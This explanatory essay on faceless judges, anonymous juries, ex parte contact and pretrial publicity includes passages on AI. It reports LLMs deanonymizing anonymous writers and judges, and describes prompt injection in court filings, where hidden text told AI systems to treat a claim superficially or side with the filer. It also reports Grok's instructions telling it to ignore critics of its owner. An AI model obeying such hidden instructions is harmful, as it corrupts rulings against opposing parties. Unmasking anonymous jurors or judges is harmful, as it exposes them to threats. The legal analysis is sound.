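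Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, introduced faceless courts in 1992, soon after he dissolved Congress and took control of the judiciary. The country was fighting two guerrilla movements, the Shining Path and Túpac Amaru. Judges and prosecutors used codes instead of names, and in the civilian courts they sat behind dark glass while a device distorted their voices. Military courts tried civilians accused of treason.

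Human Rights Watch concluded in 1995 that hundreds of the people these courts had tried or convicted were innocent. It blamed planted evidence, perjury, mistaken identity and typing errors in court papers. By 1996, when Human Rights Watch published *Presumption of Guilt*, Fujimori had accepted that the courts had imprisoned innocent people. The government planned to pardon many of them, but critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Peru May Free Many Who Deny Terrorist Ties* objected that a pardon would forgive these prisoners for crimes they had not committed.

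Anonymity probably made these errors harder to catch, because outsiders could not see whether the same judge kept convicting people on the same informer's word. But it did not cause all of them. Defendants often could not question the witnesses against them, and guards sometimes brought defence lawyers into military courts blindfolded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Convened for Special Circumstances, Tribunals Have a Way of Expanding*.

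### *Castillo Petruzzi* and the right to know the judge

In October 1993 Peru arrested four Chileans accused of belonging to Túpac Amaru. A military court tried them blindfolded and bound to chairs, refused to let them examine the evidence, and sentenced them all to life in prison, according to Loyola Law School's *Castillo Petruzzi et al v. Peru*. In 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Peru had violated their right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal.

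Much of the court's reasoning concerned the military, which was both fighting the guerrillas and judging them. A government minister appointed the highest military judges, who controlled their subordinates' promotions. The court then reasoned that defendants could not assess the competence of a judge whose identity they did not know, and that Peruvian law did not allow these judges to recuse themselves anyway.

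The court's case law on Peru also covers bias. *Los “jueces sin rostro”* (2025), a critique by the Mexican policy research group México Evalúa, quotes it as holding that concealing judges' identities prevents defendants from finding out whether they have grounds to seek a judge's removal. A court could partly solve this by having an official who knows the judge's name check for shareholdings and relatives. But the official would not know about a personal conflict, such as an old dispute over land between the judge and the defendant, which often only the defendant could report.

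### The revival in Mexico

The 2024 amendment that introduced judicial elections in Mexico also lets the body that runs the courts conceal judges' identities in organised crime cases. In June 2025 President Claudia Sheinbaum sent Congress a bill setting out the details. Supporters say hidden judges would be safe from "plata o plomo" (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet.

México Evalúa replies that no data show that faceless judges are more honest. It adds that Mexico has had a law since 2012 to protect people involved in criminal trials but has never applied it effectively. Quintana Roo has put faceless judges in its state constitution even though organised crime is a federal matter. Outside Mexico, Rio de Janeiro adopted them in 2019, Ecuador in 2020, and El Salvador in 2022 under its state of emergency.

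Mexico's version has an unusual difficulty because its judges are elected. Their names appear on ballots, so the court can hide only which of them has a particular case. Expansión, a Mexican news magazine, noted that the new law would therefore have to regulate how courts assign cases. In a judicial circuit with eight criminal judges, a cartel that does not know which one has the case could threaten all eight.

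### Anonymous juries in the United States

Most accounts date the first fully anonymous American jury to a 1977 trial in New York (Ressler, 2024, *Juror Privacy via Anonymity*). The judge feared for the jurors because people had tried to influence juries in similar cases. Every federal appeals court except the Tenth Circuit has since approved the practice. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, courts generally must have a strong reason to believe that the jury needs protection and must take reasonable precautions against prejudice to the defendant. One appeals court considers the defendant's links to organised crime, membership of a group able to harm jurors, past interference with witnesses or courts, and likely sentence, as well as publicity.

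Some judges withhold jurors' names from everyone outside the court, including the parties. Others withhold them only from the public, as the judge did in Donald Trump's 2024 hush-money trial. That protects jurors from strangers but not from the defendant. Either way, lawyers can usually question jurors about their opinions and remove some jurors, whereas Peruvian defendants had no way to challenge a faceless judge.

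Anonymity may make juries harsher. The American Judges Association's *Anonymous Juries* (2018) cites a mock-jury experiment in which anonymous jurors returned about 15 percent more guilty verdicts. Comparing real verdicts would be a poor test of this effect, because judges grant anonymity mostly in cases with frightening defendants, and the evidence in those cases may also be stronger.

Anonymous jurors may convict more often because they conclude that the defendant must be dangerous. The trial judge in the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Nicodemo Scarfo* (1988) tried to prevent this by telling jurors that he had never heard of a defendant trying to harm a juror, and that anonymity protected both sides. Sherri Hardeman, a juror in the 2021 trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd, told Ressler that anonymity and the heavy security "reinforced how serious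 the threat could be". Ressler proposes making anonymity routine, so that jurors read nothing into it. That would not help if the cause is instead that jurors feel less answerable for their verdict.

The Chauvin jurors' anonymity was also imperfect. Broadcasters carried their voices during jury selection, and one juror's colleagues worked out why the juror had been away from work for so long. A journalist contacted that juror on the day of the verdict, more than six months before the court released the names.

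Courts sometimes reveal more about anonymous jurors than they realise. In a 1993 Florida trial, the public learned that Juror 132 was a Navy veteran, apparently in his thirties, who managed a 7-Eleven, had worked in a hospital and had a brother in the Philadelphia police. Identifying him then would have taken a determined reporter. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the web for 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, using profiles stripped of names and direct links. The agents correctly identified 67 percent of the users, and 90 percent of the names they gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4, so trying to identify a whole jury would cost less than $50. These users had originally linked their accounts to their real names, so people who try to hide would probably be harder to find.

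### Hiding the parties from the judge

The parties can also be kept anonymous, since a judge who does not know whom a ruling will help cannot favour that party. Courts can rarely do this, because the facts of a case usually identify the parties and the judge needs their names to check for conflicts of interest. It is easier to keep decision-makers from knowing who chose them.

In arbitration, a private alternative to court, each side commonly appoints one member of a three-person panel. An arbitrator who votes for the side that appointed them may have been chosen because they already agreed with it. In a 2017 experiment, Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev tested whether the appointment itself also creates bias. They gave arbitration professionals a hypothetical case and told each one that a randomly selected side had appointed them. The professionals tended to favour that side. Concealing from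 arbitrators which side appointed them should remove this bias, but it would not stop parties from choosing sympathetic arbitrators.

Expert witnesses have the same problem, since one side normally finds and pays them. In 2010 the law professor Christopher Robertson proposed that an intermediary should pick a qualified expert at random and pass on the file without revealing which side had asked. That side could then use the opinion in court or drop it. In a later mock-jury experiment by Robertson and David Yokum, a blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a favourable verdict, which would give parties a reason to risk an unwelcome answer. A party could abuse the system by asking repeatedly, so the jury would need to know how many experts the party had consulted. If one expert in five would support a weak claim, a party that consults five has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one who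 does.

Blinding is less reliable when an AI model grades other models, because the grader may recognise the author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Identifying a judge from a text

Unlike jurors, judges usually have to give written reasons, and their writing can identify them. The US Supreme Court leaves 10 to 15 percent of its opinions unsigned. According to Texas Law's *AI Unmasks Unsigned Supreme Court Opinions* (2025), the practice may have shielded justices from threats over desegregation in the 1950s.

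A program described in the ABA Journal article *Which justice favors the word 'utterly'?* identified who wrote Supreme Court opinions with 81 percent accuracy. In *Lifting the American Supreme Court Veil*, Avraham, Nasser and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 4,069 opinions by 17 justices. When the author was known, the model was right 91 percent of the time. It also attributed *Trump v. Anderson*, the unsigned 2024 ruling that kept Trump on Colorado's ballot, to Justice Alito with 90 percent confidence, but nobody outside the Court can check that. Help from law clerks may make a justice's style harder to recognize. *Detecting multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions using function words* (2011) starts from the idea that justices who delegate more of their writing have a less uniform style.

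Judges also have citation habits. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, recorded which precedents federal trial judges cited in the first tenth of their cases, then used those records to predict whether plaintiffs would win later ones. The most confident predictions were right more than 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For 6 to 8 percent of judges, the predictions beat chance across all their rulings. Some of this accuracy may reflect the court a judge sits on, since courts differ in the precedents they use.

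Mahari and Lera predicted the rulings of known judges and did not try to identify anonymous ones. But habits that last a career could help identify an anonymous judge, and a party that had identified one could use such predictions to decide whether to settle or whom to pressure.

The newest models can identify anonymous writers without special training or a list of possible names. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews that were written for a 2020 machine-learning conference and had never been public. It named the right reviewer for 55 percent of them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it a list of 3,672 possible names, far longer than a list of the judges on a court would be, raised its accuracy from 55 to 76 percent.

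The model identified none of the reviews by people it rated as completely unfamiliar and 76 percent of those by people it rated as most familiar. Judges who have published signed rulings for years are probably closer to the familiar group, and most jurors to the unfamiliar one. But Desai and colleagues did not test court rulings, and legal writing may be too formulaic to give the same results.

Disguising writing style offers some protection. When another model rewrote a set of private reviews to hide their authors' style, two leading models' accuracy in identifying the authors fell from about 41 to 15 percent. Rewriting research papers barely helped, because their content still pointed to the authors. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, also made authors harder to identify by targeting the features that had revealed their identities.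 Rewriting is riskier for a judge than for a reviewer, since later courts may rely on the exact wording of a ruling.

### Secrecy for a day and secrecy for years

To prevent bribery, secrecy only has to last until the verdict, much as Athens only had to keep its juries unknown until the morning of the trial. An anonymous jury can therefore stay unidentified long enough in a one-day trial, but a judge who issues written orders during a two-year case is much easier to identify before the verdict.

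Protection against revenge has to last much longer. A published opinion stays available to every later model, and models are improving quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 17 percent of a set of Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, identified 31 percent. A judge who expects a future model to reveal who wrote an opinion may give in to a threat today. Omitting the reasons from opinions would be safer for the judge, but it would remove the main way to hold a secure judge to account.

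Anonymity partly protects judges and jurors against a persuasive AI system. A system that does not know who a juror is has more difficulty tailoring an argument to that juror's history, but it can still use an argument that works on almost everyone.

Anonymity fares worst on the ubiquitous test, because a developer does not need to work out the identity of someone who has logged in to its product. An anonymous judge who drafts a ruling with an AI assistant made by the defendant may reveal both their name and the decision to the company in advance. A model asked who wrote a text may also find the answer in the user's account details. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, quote the user's email address when attributing a text that the user had written. Courts that hide their judges' identities would need to give them accounts without names, or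 run the models on the courts' own computers.

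## The ban on private contact with the judge

Most judges work under their own names, and anyone can find out where to write to them. But courts forbid ex parte contact (Latin for "from one side"), meaning contact that the other side has no chance to answer. A letter to the judge from a defendant's neighbour counts as ex parte contact even if it is entirely true, because the prosecutor can't question the neighbour.

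### What judges and agency officials may not do

Most American states base their rules for judges on a model code written by the American Bar Association. Rule 2.9 of that code contains the ban. Under the version in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Code of Judicial Conduct* (2015), a judge may not "initiate, permit, or consider" ex parte communications about a pending or impending case, so a judge who only listens also breaks the rule. The model code allows some exceptions.

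| Permitted contact | Condition |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, administration or an emergency | It does not touch the substance of the case, the judge reasonably believes nobody will gain an advantage, and the judge promptly tells the other parties |
| Court staff and other judges | The judge tries to avoid hearing facts from outside the record and still decides the case personally |
| A disinterested expert on the law | The advice is in writing, and the parties know in advance who will give it and can respond |
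| Separate settlement talks with each side | The parties consent |
| Contact that a law expressly allows, such as a request for a search warrant | The law sets the terms |

The details vary by state. Hawaii lets court staff give a judge facts from outside the record if the judge tells the parties in time, according to *Haw. Code. Jud. Cond. 2.9*.

Rule 2.9 also bars judges from looking for facts themselves. They may consider only the evidence the parties present and facts too well established to need proof (those open to "judicial notice"), such as the date of a public holiday. ABA Journal's *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases* reports that the ABA has applied this ban to the internet. A judge who suspects a witness of lying may not search the witness's social media posts.

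The bar covers adjudicative facts, which concern the particular parties and events. Judges may research the law freely, and they have more freedom with legislative facts, which are general facts about the world that help a court decide what the law should be. Cases about AI will make this distinction harder to draw. Whether OpenAI's staff saw a warning before the July attack is an adjudicative fact, but a negligence case could also depend on a general fact, such as whether developers can usually predict what their agents will do.

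Federal agencies have their own ban in section 557(d) of Title 5, which Congress added in 1976 through the Government in the Sunshine Act, as an opinion by Judge Edwards notes. It governs contact with outsiders, whereas section 554(d) separates an agency's investigators from its adjudicators. The National Archives text forbids any "interested person outside the agency" to communicate privately about the merits with anyone involved in the decision, and forbids those officials to communicate that way with the outsider. The statutory definition, quoted in a court opinion on FindLaw, covers spoken and written communications off the public record and without reasonable notice to all parties, but not questions about when a decision is due.

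Section 557(d) applies only to formal hearings. It takes effect no later than when the agency announces the hearing, and earlier for anyone who already knows a hearing is coming.

### Telling the other side

A judge who receives a private message by accident can usually keep the case. Under Rule 2.9 the judge must promptly tell the parties what was in the message and let them respond. Agency officials must put written messages on the public record, along with a memorandum of anything said aloud. If a party knowingly broke the rule, the agency can require that party to explain why it should not lose the case for that reason.

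In 2017 members of the public sent the judges of a federal appeals court a large number of emails about President Trump's restrictions on travel to the United States. The court's technical staff built a filter, and the clerk notified all the parties about the emails, according to *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies* (2017). Neither step required proof that the emails had changed a judge's mind.

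Disclosure of a private conversation depends on the judge. The National Center for State Courts' *Ex Parte Communications* describes a New York judge who heard from two people that a defendant had violated a protection order. He told nobody about the conversations, then repeated the accusation as fact in a pre-trial conference and again when he accepted the defendant's plea. The state's judicial conduct commission publicly admonished him in 2017.

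### When private contact undoes a decision

If a contact is discovered after the decision, a court has to decide whether the result can stand. During Elmer Remmer's trial for tax evasion, somebody told a juror that he could profit from a verdict in Remmer's favour. The juror told the judge, who informed the prosecutors but not the defence. The FBI investigated during the trial, and the judge and prosecutors concluded that the remark was a joke. Remmer read about it in a newspaper after the jury convicted him.

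In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court held that private contact with a juror about the case is "presumptively prejudicial". The government has to show that it was harmless, at a hearing the defence can attend. The trial court held that hearing and found no harm, but in 1956 the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the FBI's questions had probably unsettled the juror at least as much as the remark that prompted them. Lower courts have since disagreed about how strong the presumption is.

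The leading case on agencies began with an illegal strike by PATCO, the air traffic controllers' union, in August 1981. The Federal Labor Relations Authority had to decide whether PATCO could continue to represent controllers. While the case was pending, Albert Shanker, who led a teachers' union, had dinner with Leon Applewhaite, one of the agency's three members, and argued that revoking PATCO's right to represent controllers would be too harsh. The Secretary of Transportation had also telephoned Applewhaite to ask for a quick decision. The agency revoked that right.

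In *PATCO v. FLRA* (1982), the federal appeals court in Washington had an outside hearing officer question the people involved. It then asked whether the contacts had "irrevocably tainted" the process and made the result unfair. It considered how serious the contacts were, whether they might have influenced the decision, whether the side that made them had benefited, whether the other side had been able to reply, and whether a new hearing would achieve anything. Shanker had argued for the union over dinner with Applewhaite, who then voted against it. The court thought the conversation was improper but let the decision stand.

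*Remmer* is stricter, perhaps because jurors don't explain their verdicts. An agency has to explain its decision, so a court can check whether the evidence supports it. But both courts relied on witnesses who could describe what someone said and when.

### What the ban takes for granted

The argument for dealing with private influence in this way has four premises.

1. Influence arrives in separate events, such as a call or a letter.
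2. Each event has a sender whom somebody can identify and a recipient who realises that it concerns the case.
3. The recipient can repeat what the sender said.
4. Once the other side has answered, little unfairness remains.

Suppose a lawyer at a dinner tells a judge that everyone in the industry thinks the plaintiff is a fraud. The judge knows who spoke and what the remark was about, and can write it down for the plaintiff to answer. But disclosure depends on honesty, since only the judge and the lawyer heard the remark and both may prefer to keep quiet about it.

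An amicus brief is an argument from someone who is not a party to the case but wants to inform the court. It may come from a close ally of the defendant and influence the judge far more than a private remark at dinner. It is still proper because its author files it openly and the plaintiff can reply. The US Supreme Court also requires most who file one to disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief or a party helped pay for it.

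Suppose the judge in California's case against OpenAI asks ChatGPT whether developers can predict what their agents will do. The exchange is an identifiable event, and a saved transcript would be more reliable than anyone's memory of a dinner conversation. But nobody at OpenAI chose to address the judge, and the judge may think of the exchange as research.

Existing rules cover some versions of this. The ban on factual research forbids the judge from asking ChatGPT what happened in July. When the question is about the law, ChatGPT resembles the legal expert in the table more than a legal database, because it composes advice for the particular question. Judges may search a database without telling anyone, but the expert must be disinterested, and a product made by the defendant is unlikely to qualify. Questions about AI in general fall between questions about the events and questions about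 the law, because they may concern only legislative facts.

The judge could give both sides the question and the answer. California's lawyers could then point out what the answer omitted. But the question would reveal what was troubling the judge, and both sides would adjust their arguments to it. Judges can discuss such doubts with a clerk in confidence.

### Hidden instructions in court filings

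Some litigants have tried to reach the judge's software instead of the judge, using hidden instructions. A hidden instruction, also called prompt injection, is text that people cannot see, placed in a document to steer any AI system that reads it. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, explain that a language model receives its user's request and the document in a single stream of text, and that no reliable barrier stops it from treating part of the document as an order. In a blog post, *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Judge Schlegel raised the possibility that a judge would read one document while the court's software read another.

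On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, punished two lawyers for hiding instructions to AI systems in a court filing. The filing was a worker's claim for about 842,500 reais over unpaid wages and other benefits. The hidden instructions were for any AI system to respond to the claim only superficially and leave the worker's documents unchallenged.

Accounts differ on who detected the prompt injection. Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, credits Galileu, an AI tool used in Brazil's labour courts, while Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, credits the judge, who noticed something odd about the document. The court fined the lawyers about 84,250 reais ($16,000), or 10 percent of the claim, and reported them to the bar.

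Brazilian law normally lets only the bar punish lawyers, to protect their independence. In the ruling, which Sagin quotes, the court held that this protection does not cover sabotage of the justice system, and that the worker was not to blame because only a lawyer can draft such a filing. It also held that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the document, even though the employer had never responded to the claim and the instruction had therefore not weakened any defence.

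The lawyers publicly rejected the fine and, according to Tavares (2026) in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, said the text was meant to protect their client from AI. This explanation doesn't fit an instruction to treat their own side's documents leniently, though it would fit if they were mainly targeting software the employer's lawyer might use to draft a reply.

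Other Brazilian cases soon followed. A judge in Minas Gerais fined a lawyer 8,100 reais after the opposing bank's lawyers found hidden text on all 20 pages of an appeal. In São Paulo, a court using AI tools found an instruction in a filing from the previous year. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) describes a Supreme Court case in which the lawyer admitted hiding text, said his client had not known, and blamed his distress that lower courts had not considered his argument. Justice Zanin, one of two justices who voted to fine him, said he did not use AI to analyse cases.

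The person who files a document may not be the one who tampered with it. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that the same court fined another lawyer 5,000 reais, and that he said a colleague had given him the finished document. The fined lawyer has appealed, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026). CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), which gives guidance to judges in Minas Gerais, considers existing law sufficient to punish hidden instructions. It suggests that judges ask the party whether the filing contains any before imposing one kind of fine.

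RedeTV! reports that a television investigation had counted 83 cases in Brazil by early November. Days later, Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, reported that one high court alone had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. These counts include only detected cases, so they cannot show how common the practice is or whether any instruction changed a ruling.

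### *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*

The first American sanction came on 6 August 2026. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut for alleged privacy violations and discrimination. After the court refused one of his requests, he hid text in a later filing telling any AI system to agree with him and help reverse the refusal.

The court found the hidden text because two of Elliott's filings seemed to have too much white space. Judge Walter Spader warned him not to conceal text again. Elliott then hid jokes and a link to a SpongeBob clip in further filings, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

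Spader's decision, quoted by 404 Media, rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". He likened the hidden text to ex parte contact, because the other side could not see or answer it, and to sending an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* argues that this comparison makes hidden text an issue of fair procedure as well as cybersecurity.

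The comparison is imperfect. Elliott's text was in the public court file, and the company's lawyers could have found it by examining the document closely. There was also no private conversation with the judge, because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings. But a party can answer only what it knows about, and Elliott had tried to keep people from noticing the text. The comparison fits the Brazilian instruction less well if its target was the employer's lawyer, because that would be closer to tampering with an opponent's files.

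Elliott said he had been auditing the court. He argued that the text would be harmless if the court used no AI and would reveal the AI if it did. He left out the possibility that the software would follow the text's instructions and nobody would notice. An audit also did not need an instruction to take his side. Spader found the explanation unpersuasive and held that a failed attempt was still improper, just as a concealed lie is improper even if its target never reads it.

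The sanction was narrow, letting Elliott continue his case but requiring him to file on paper. Alston & Bird describes the paper requirement as preventing further attempts, since hidden instructions are a digital tactic. Elliott objected that clerks may scan paper filings, which would turn them back into digital text. The order probably does more to deter him than to make concealment impossible.

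404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against him and, when asked about hidden instructions, said it had noticed and ignored one. One test cannot show how often a model would ignore such instructions, but it suggests that crude ones may fail even when a court uses AI.

Neither court waited for proof of harm. The effect of the contact mattered in *Remmer* and *PATCO* because those cases concerned whether to undo a decision, which burdens everyone. A court can punish the person who made the contact without changing the result.

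### Contact by AI agents and chatbots

An AI agent told to win a licence for its developer might email the agency's hearing officer without anyone asking it to. Section 557(d) applies to a person who makes a private communication or knowingly causes one. The agent is not a person, and its developer may not have known about the email. A court could treat the email as the developer's own act, but the agency can penalise a party only for a knowing violation. Rule 2.9 works better here because it requires a judge to disclose an improper message whether or not the sender meant to break a rule.

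The speed of AI agents makes it harder to record private messages and show them to the other side, but it has less effect on the ban itself. If agents sent 10,000 differently worded messages, a clerk who spent one minute recording each would need about 167 hours, and the other side would then have to read them. A filter largely solves this, since messages that no adjudicator reads cannot influence anyone. Software can also search old filings for hidden text, which stays in the file for years. According to Sagin, one Brazilian database held 3.6 billion court documents as plain text by 2023.

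The effect of a persuasive message is harder to correct, because disclosure works only if the other side's reply undoes the judge's first impression. In a 2005 study, Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave judges hypothetical cases containing information they were supposed to ignore. The information influenced many of their decisions, though not in every kind of case. A reply from the other side may work better than an instruction to ignore the message, but a more convincing message needs a better reply. The ban therefore matters more against a persuasive AI system, and disclosure afterwards is a weaker substitute for it.

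A party that makes the judge's AI model does not need to hide text in a filing, because it can change the model. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its standing instructions included a line directing it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the line. A court could still treat such a line much like an instruction hidden in a filing, because somebody wrote it on a date that could be established.

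A model could also acquire a slant towards its developer in training, and the developer may not have intended it or even know about it. Models can overrate their own summaries, which is called self-preference bias, but this does not show that they favour their developers in legal disputes. A party could look for such a slant by asking the model the same questions about its developer and about rival companies many times. That could reveal an average tendency, but a hearing like Remmer's would still have no remark to examine and no sender to question.

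Rule 2.9 concerns communications about a pending or impending case, so it probably does not cover the gradual influence of an AI model on a judge's view of its developer. The judge may have absorbed a slightly favourable picture of the company from hundreds of unrelated answers before anyone thought of suing. Each answer could be too slight to mention, and the judge would have had no reason to keep them. Disclosing which model the judge used would at least let the other side argue that the model's picture of the company was wrong.

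## Keeping outside information from juries

Information can reach jurors without anybody contacting them. A juror may have read about the arrest before the trial, or may look up the defendant during it. News reports often include things that a judge would keep out of the trial, such as an earlier conviction or a confession the police obtained illegally. A defendant cannot answer a news story that nobody mentions in court, and may never learn that a juror has read it.

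### What a judge can do

Judges have six main ways to keep such information from affecting a verdict, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | How it should work | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Admonition | The judge tells jurors to avoid outside information and disregard any they have met | Jurors being willing and able to obey |
| Questioning of prospective jurors (voir dire) | The judge or lawyers ask what people have heard, and the judge removes anyone who cannot be fair | Jurors knowing that they are biased and admitting it |
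| Delay | The court postpones the trial until people have forgotten the coverage | Coverage dying down |
| Change of venue | The court moves the trial to a place where fewer people have followed the case | Coverage being local |
| Device ban | Court staff collect jurors' phones for the day or during deliberations | Jurors not looking things up at home |
| Sequestration | The court houses jurors in a hotel under guard and controls what they read and watch | Honest and careful guards |

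Sequestration is the strongest tool only against new information. It cannot remove what a juror read before the trial.

Judges routinely admonish jurors to avoid outside information, often several times in a trial, because doing so takes little effort. The Ninth Circuit's *3.2 Consideration of Evidence* is a model instruction for federal courts in the western United States. It tells jurors not to read news about the case, search the internet, consult a dictionary or visit places that come up in the trial. Jurors who come across something by accident must turn away and report it. The instruction explains that information a juror finds alone has not been tested at trial, as sworn testimony is.

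### From *Irvin* to *Skilling*

In *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), the US Supreme Court for the first time overturned a state conviction solely because of pretrial publicity. Leslie Irvin was accused of six murders around Evansville, Indiana, and the local press had reported that he had confessed. The trial moved only to the next county, where people had followed the same coverage. There were 430 prospective jurors, and almost 90 percent of those asked had some suspicion that he was guilty. So did eight of the twelve who served, though all of them promised to be fair. The Court accepted that they were sincere but gave their promises little weight. Irvin was retried, and a second jury also convicted him.

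Under *Irvin*, jurors could already know about a case as long as they could set aside what they had heard. Two years later, in *Rideau v. Louisiana*, the Court overturned a conviction because a television station had broadcast a filmed confession to a small community, and it did so without examining what the jurors had said about their impartiality. Curtner and Kassier, in *Not in Our Town*, call this kind of prejudice presumed, and distinguish it from actual prejudice, which jurors' answers reveal. They argue that a court should never use jurors' answers to decide whether to presume prejudice, and recommend opinion surveys of the community instead.

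*Sheppard v. Maxwell* (1966) made judges responsible for controlling publicity. Sam Sheppard, an Ohio doctor, was tried in 1954 for murdering his wife. Newspapers printed the jurors' names and addresses, and reporters sat so close to him that he could hardly speak to his lawyers in private. The judge let the jurors go home each night and only asked them to avoid the coverage. The Supreme Court said that judges should postpone or move a trial that publicity is reasonably likely to make unfair, and that this judge should have raised the question of sequestering the jury himself. A new jury acquitted Sheppard.

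By *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Court had become much less demanding. Jeffrey Skilling, who had run the energy company Enron, was tried in Houston, where thousands of people had lost their jobs or savings when the company collapsed. The Court ruled 6–3 that his trial had been fair. It reserved the presumption of prejudice for extreme cases and held that this was not one, because the Houston area had 4.5 million people, the news coverage contained no confession, four years had passed since Enron's collapse, and the jury had acquitted him on nine counts.

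Gross (2013) describes the result of such decisions as a "systematic dismantling" of the standard, leaving a flexible test that rarely leads a court to move a trial. *Presumed Guilty* (2020) argues that inconsistent rulings since the 1960s have confused the lower courts. A study summarised in *Extra! Extra! Read all about it* examined 1,831 articles about 20 death-penalty cases in California. The coverage was overwhelmingly negative, but the courts rarely moved the trials.

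The Court has some reason for its caution, since almost everyone has heard of the most notorious defendants and a strict rule might make them impossible to try. But as a result, American courts now depend mainly on questioning and admonishing jurors, the two weakest tools. In 2022 the Supreme Court upheld the death sentence of the Boston Marathon bomber, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, although the trial judge had refused to ask every prospective juror what they had read or seen about the case.

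### Does publicity change verdicts?

Steblay and colleagues (1999) pooled 44 tests of negative publicity with 5,755 participants. People who had seen the publicity were more likely to judge the defendant guilty, with an average correlation of 0.16. If half of all mock jurors convict, that correlation means that roughly 58 percent of those who saw the publicity would convict, compared with 42 percent of those who did not.

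*False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* (Battista, Lanciano and colleagues, 2026) summarises Hoetger and colleagues' (2022) pooled analysis of 45 publications. Negative publicity modestly increased guilty verdicts by both individual jurors and whole juries, while positive publicity reduced guilty verdicts only by individual jurors.

Steblay and colleagues found larger effects when more time passed between the publicity and the verdict, but Hoetger and colleagues found larger effects when less than a week passed. Studies with long delays may have differed in other ways, such as using real coverage of real crimes, so a court can't use either result to decide how long to wait.

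Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014), in *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, used a real trial to test whether delay and admonitions reduce the influence of pretrial publicity. The defendants were New York police officers who had fired 50 shots at a car and killed Sean Bell. Some coverage favoured the prosecution and some the officers. After dropouts, 115 participants remained in New York, where the news had been circulating for 14 months, and 156 in Boston, few of whom knew the case. The Boston group read five or ten articles with a particular slant. Over ten weeks, both groups followed the testimony online and received New York's standard admonitions to avoid the media.

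In Boston, 62.8 percent of people who read articles favouring the prosecution convicted on at least one count, compared with 40 percent of those who read articles favouring the defence. In New York the figures were 72.4 and 40.6 percent. The New Yorkers had chosen their own news, so some of their gap may reflect what they already thought of the police. This does not apply in Boston, where the researchers chose what people read. Daftary Kapur, Penrod and colleagues (2014) also found, in their fuller account, *Examining Pretrial Publicity in a Shadow Jury Paradigm*, that people who had seen more coverage tended to be more biased.

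The officers themselves avoided the problem by choosing a trial without a jury, and the judge acquitted all three.

Discussion among jurors might correct the bias or spread it. In *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, Ruva and Coy (2020) put 495 mock jurors on 96 juries. Jurors who had read publicity hostile to the defendant became more lenient during deliberations and ended up close to jurors who had read none. But on mixed juries, those who had read publicity hostile to the prosecution passed their bias on to jurors who had read nothing, so one exposed juror can influence more than one vote.

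### The objection that mock juries exaggerate

Jon Bruschke, a communication scholar, thinks these studies greatly overstate the effect. Real trials usually begin six months to two years after the defendant first appears in court, while most experiments leave only days or weeks for people to forget. In one study he cites, people read three front-page stories that named a drug dealer 17 times, and two weeks later only one person could recall the name. Bruschke also studied every federal murder trial over three years and found that conviction rates were the same with heavy publicity as with none, and highest with a little, according to Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*.

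Judges have also doubted research based on simulated trials. Richard Matsch, who presided over the Oklahoma City bombing case, trusted his own experience more, according to Daftary-Kapur and Penrod. He still moved the trial to Denver.

Bruschke's figures have the considerable advantage of coming from real verdicts. But he counted articles without recording which side they favoured, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. Notorious cases may also attract better defence lawyers, as Bruschke suggests. Devine and colleagues (2009) asked judges, lawyers and jurors in Indiana about real trials and found that publicity was linked to the verdict mainly when the evidence was neither strong nor weak. That would reconcile many of the conflicting findings. Publicity probably makes little difference in most trials, because the evidence decides them, but more in close ones. A trial about whether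 a developer should have foreseen what its AI agents did could well be close.

### Can jurors disregard what they know?

Judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard what they have already heard, which jurors may be unable to do. In 2006 Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 experiments in which mock jurors heard evidence that the judge then excluded. The evidence still affected their verdicts, though less when the judge explained why it was excluded.

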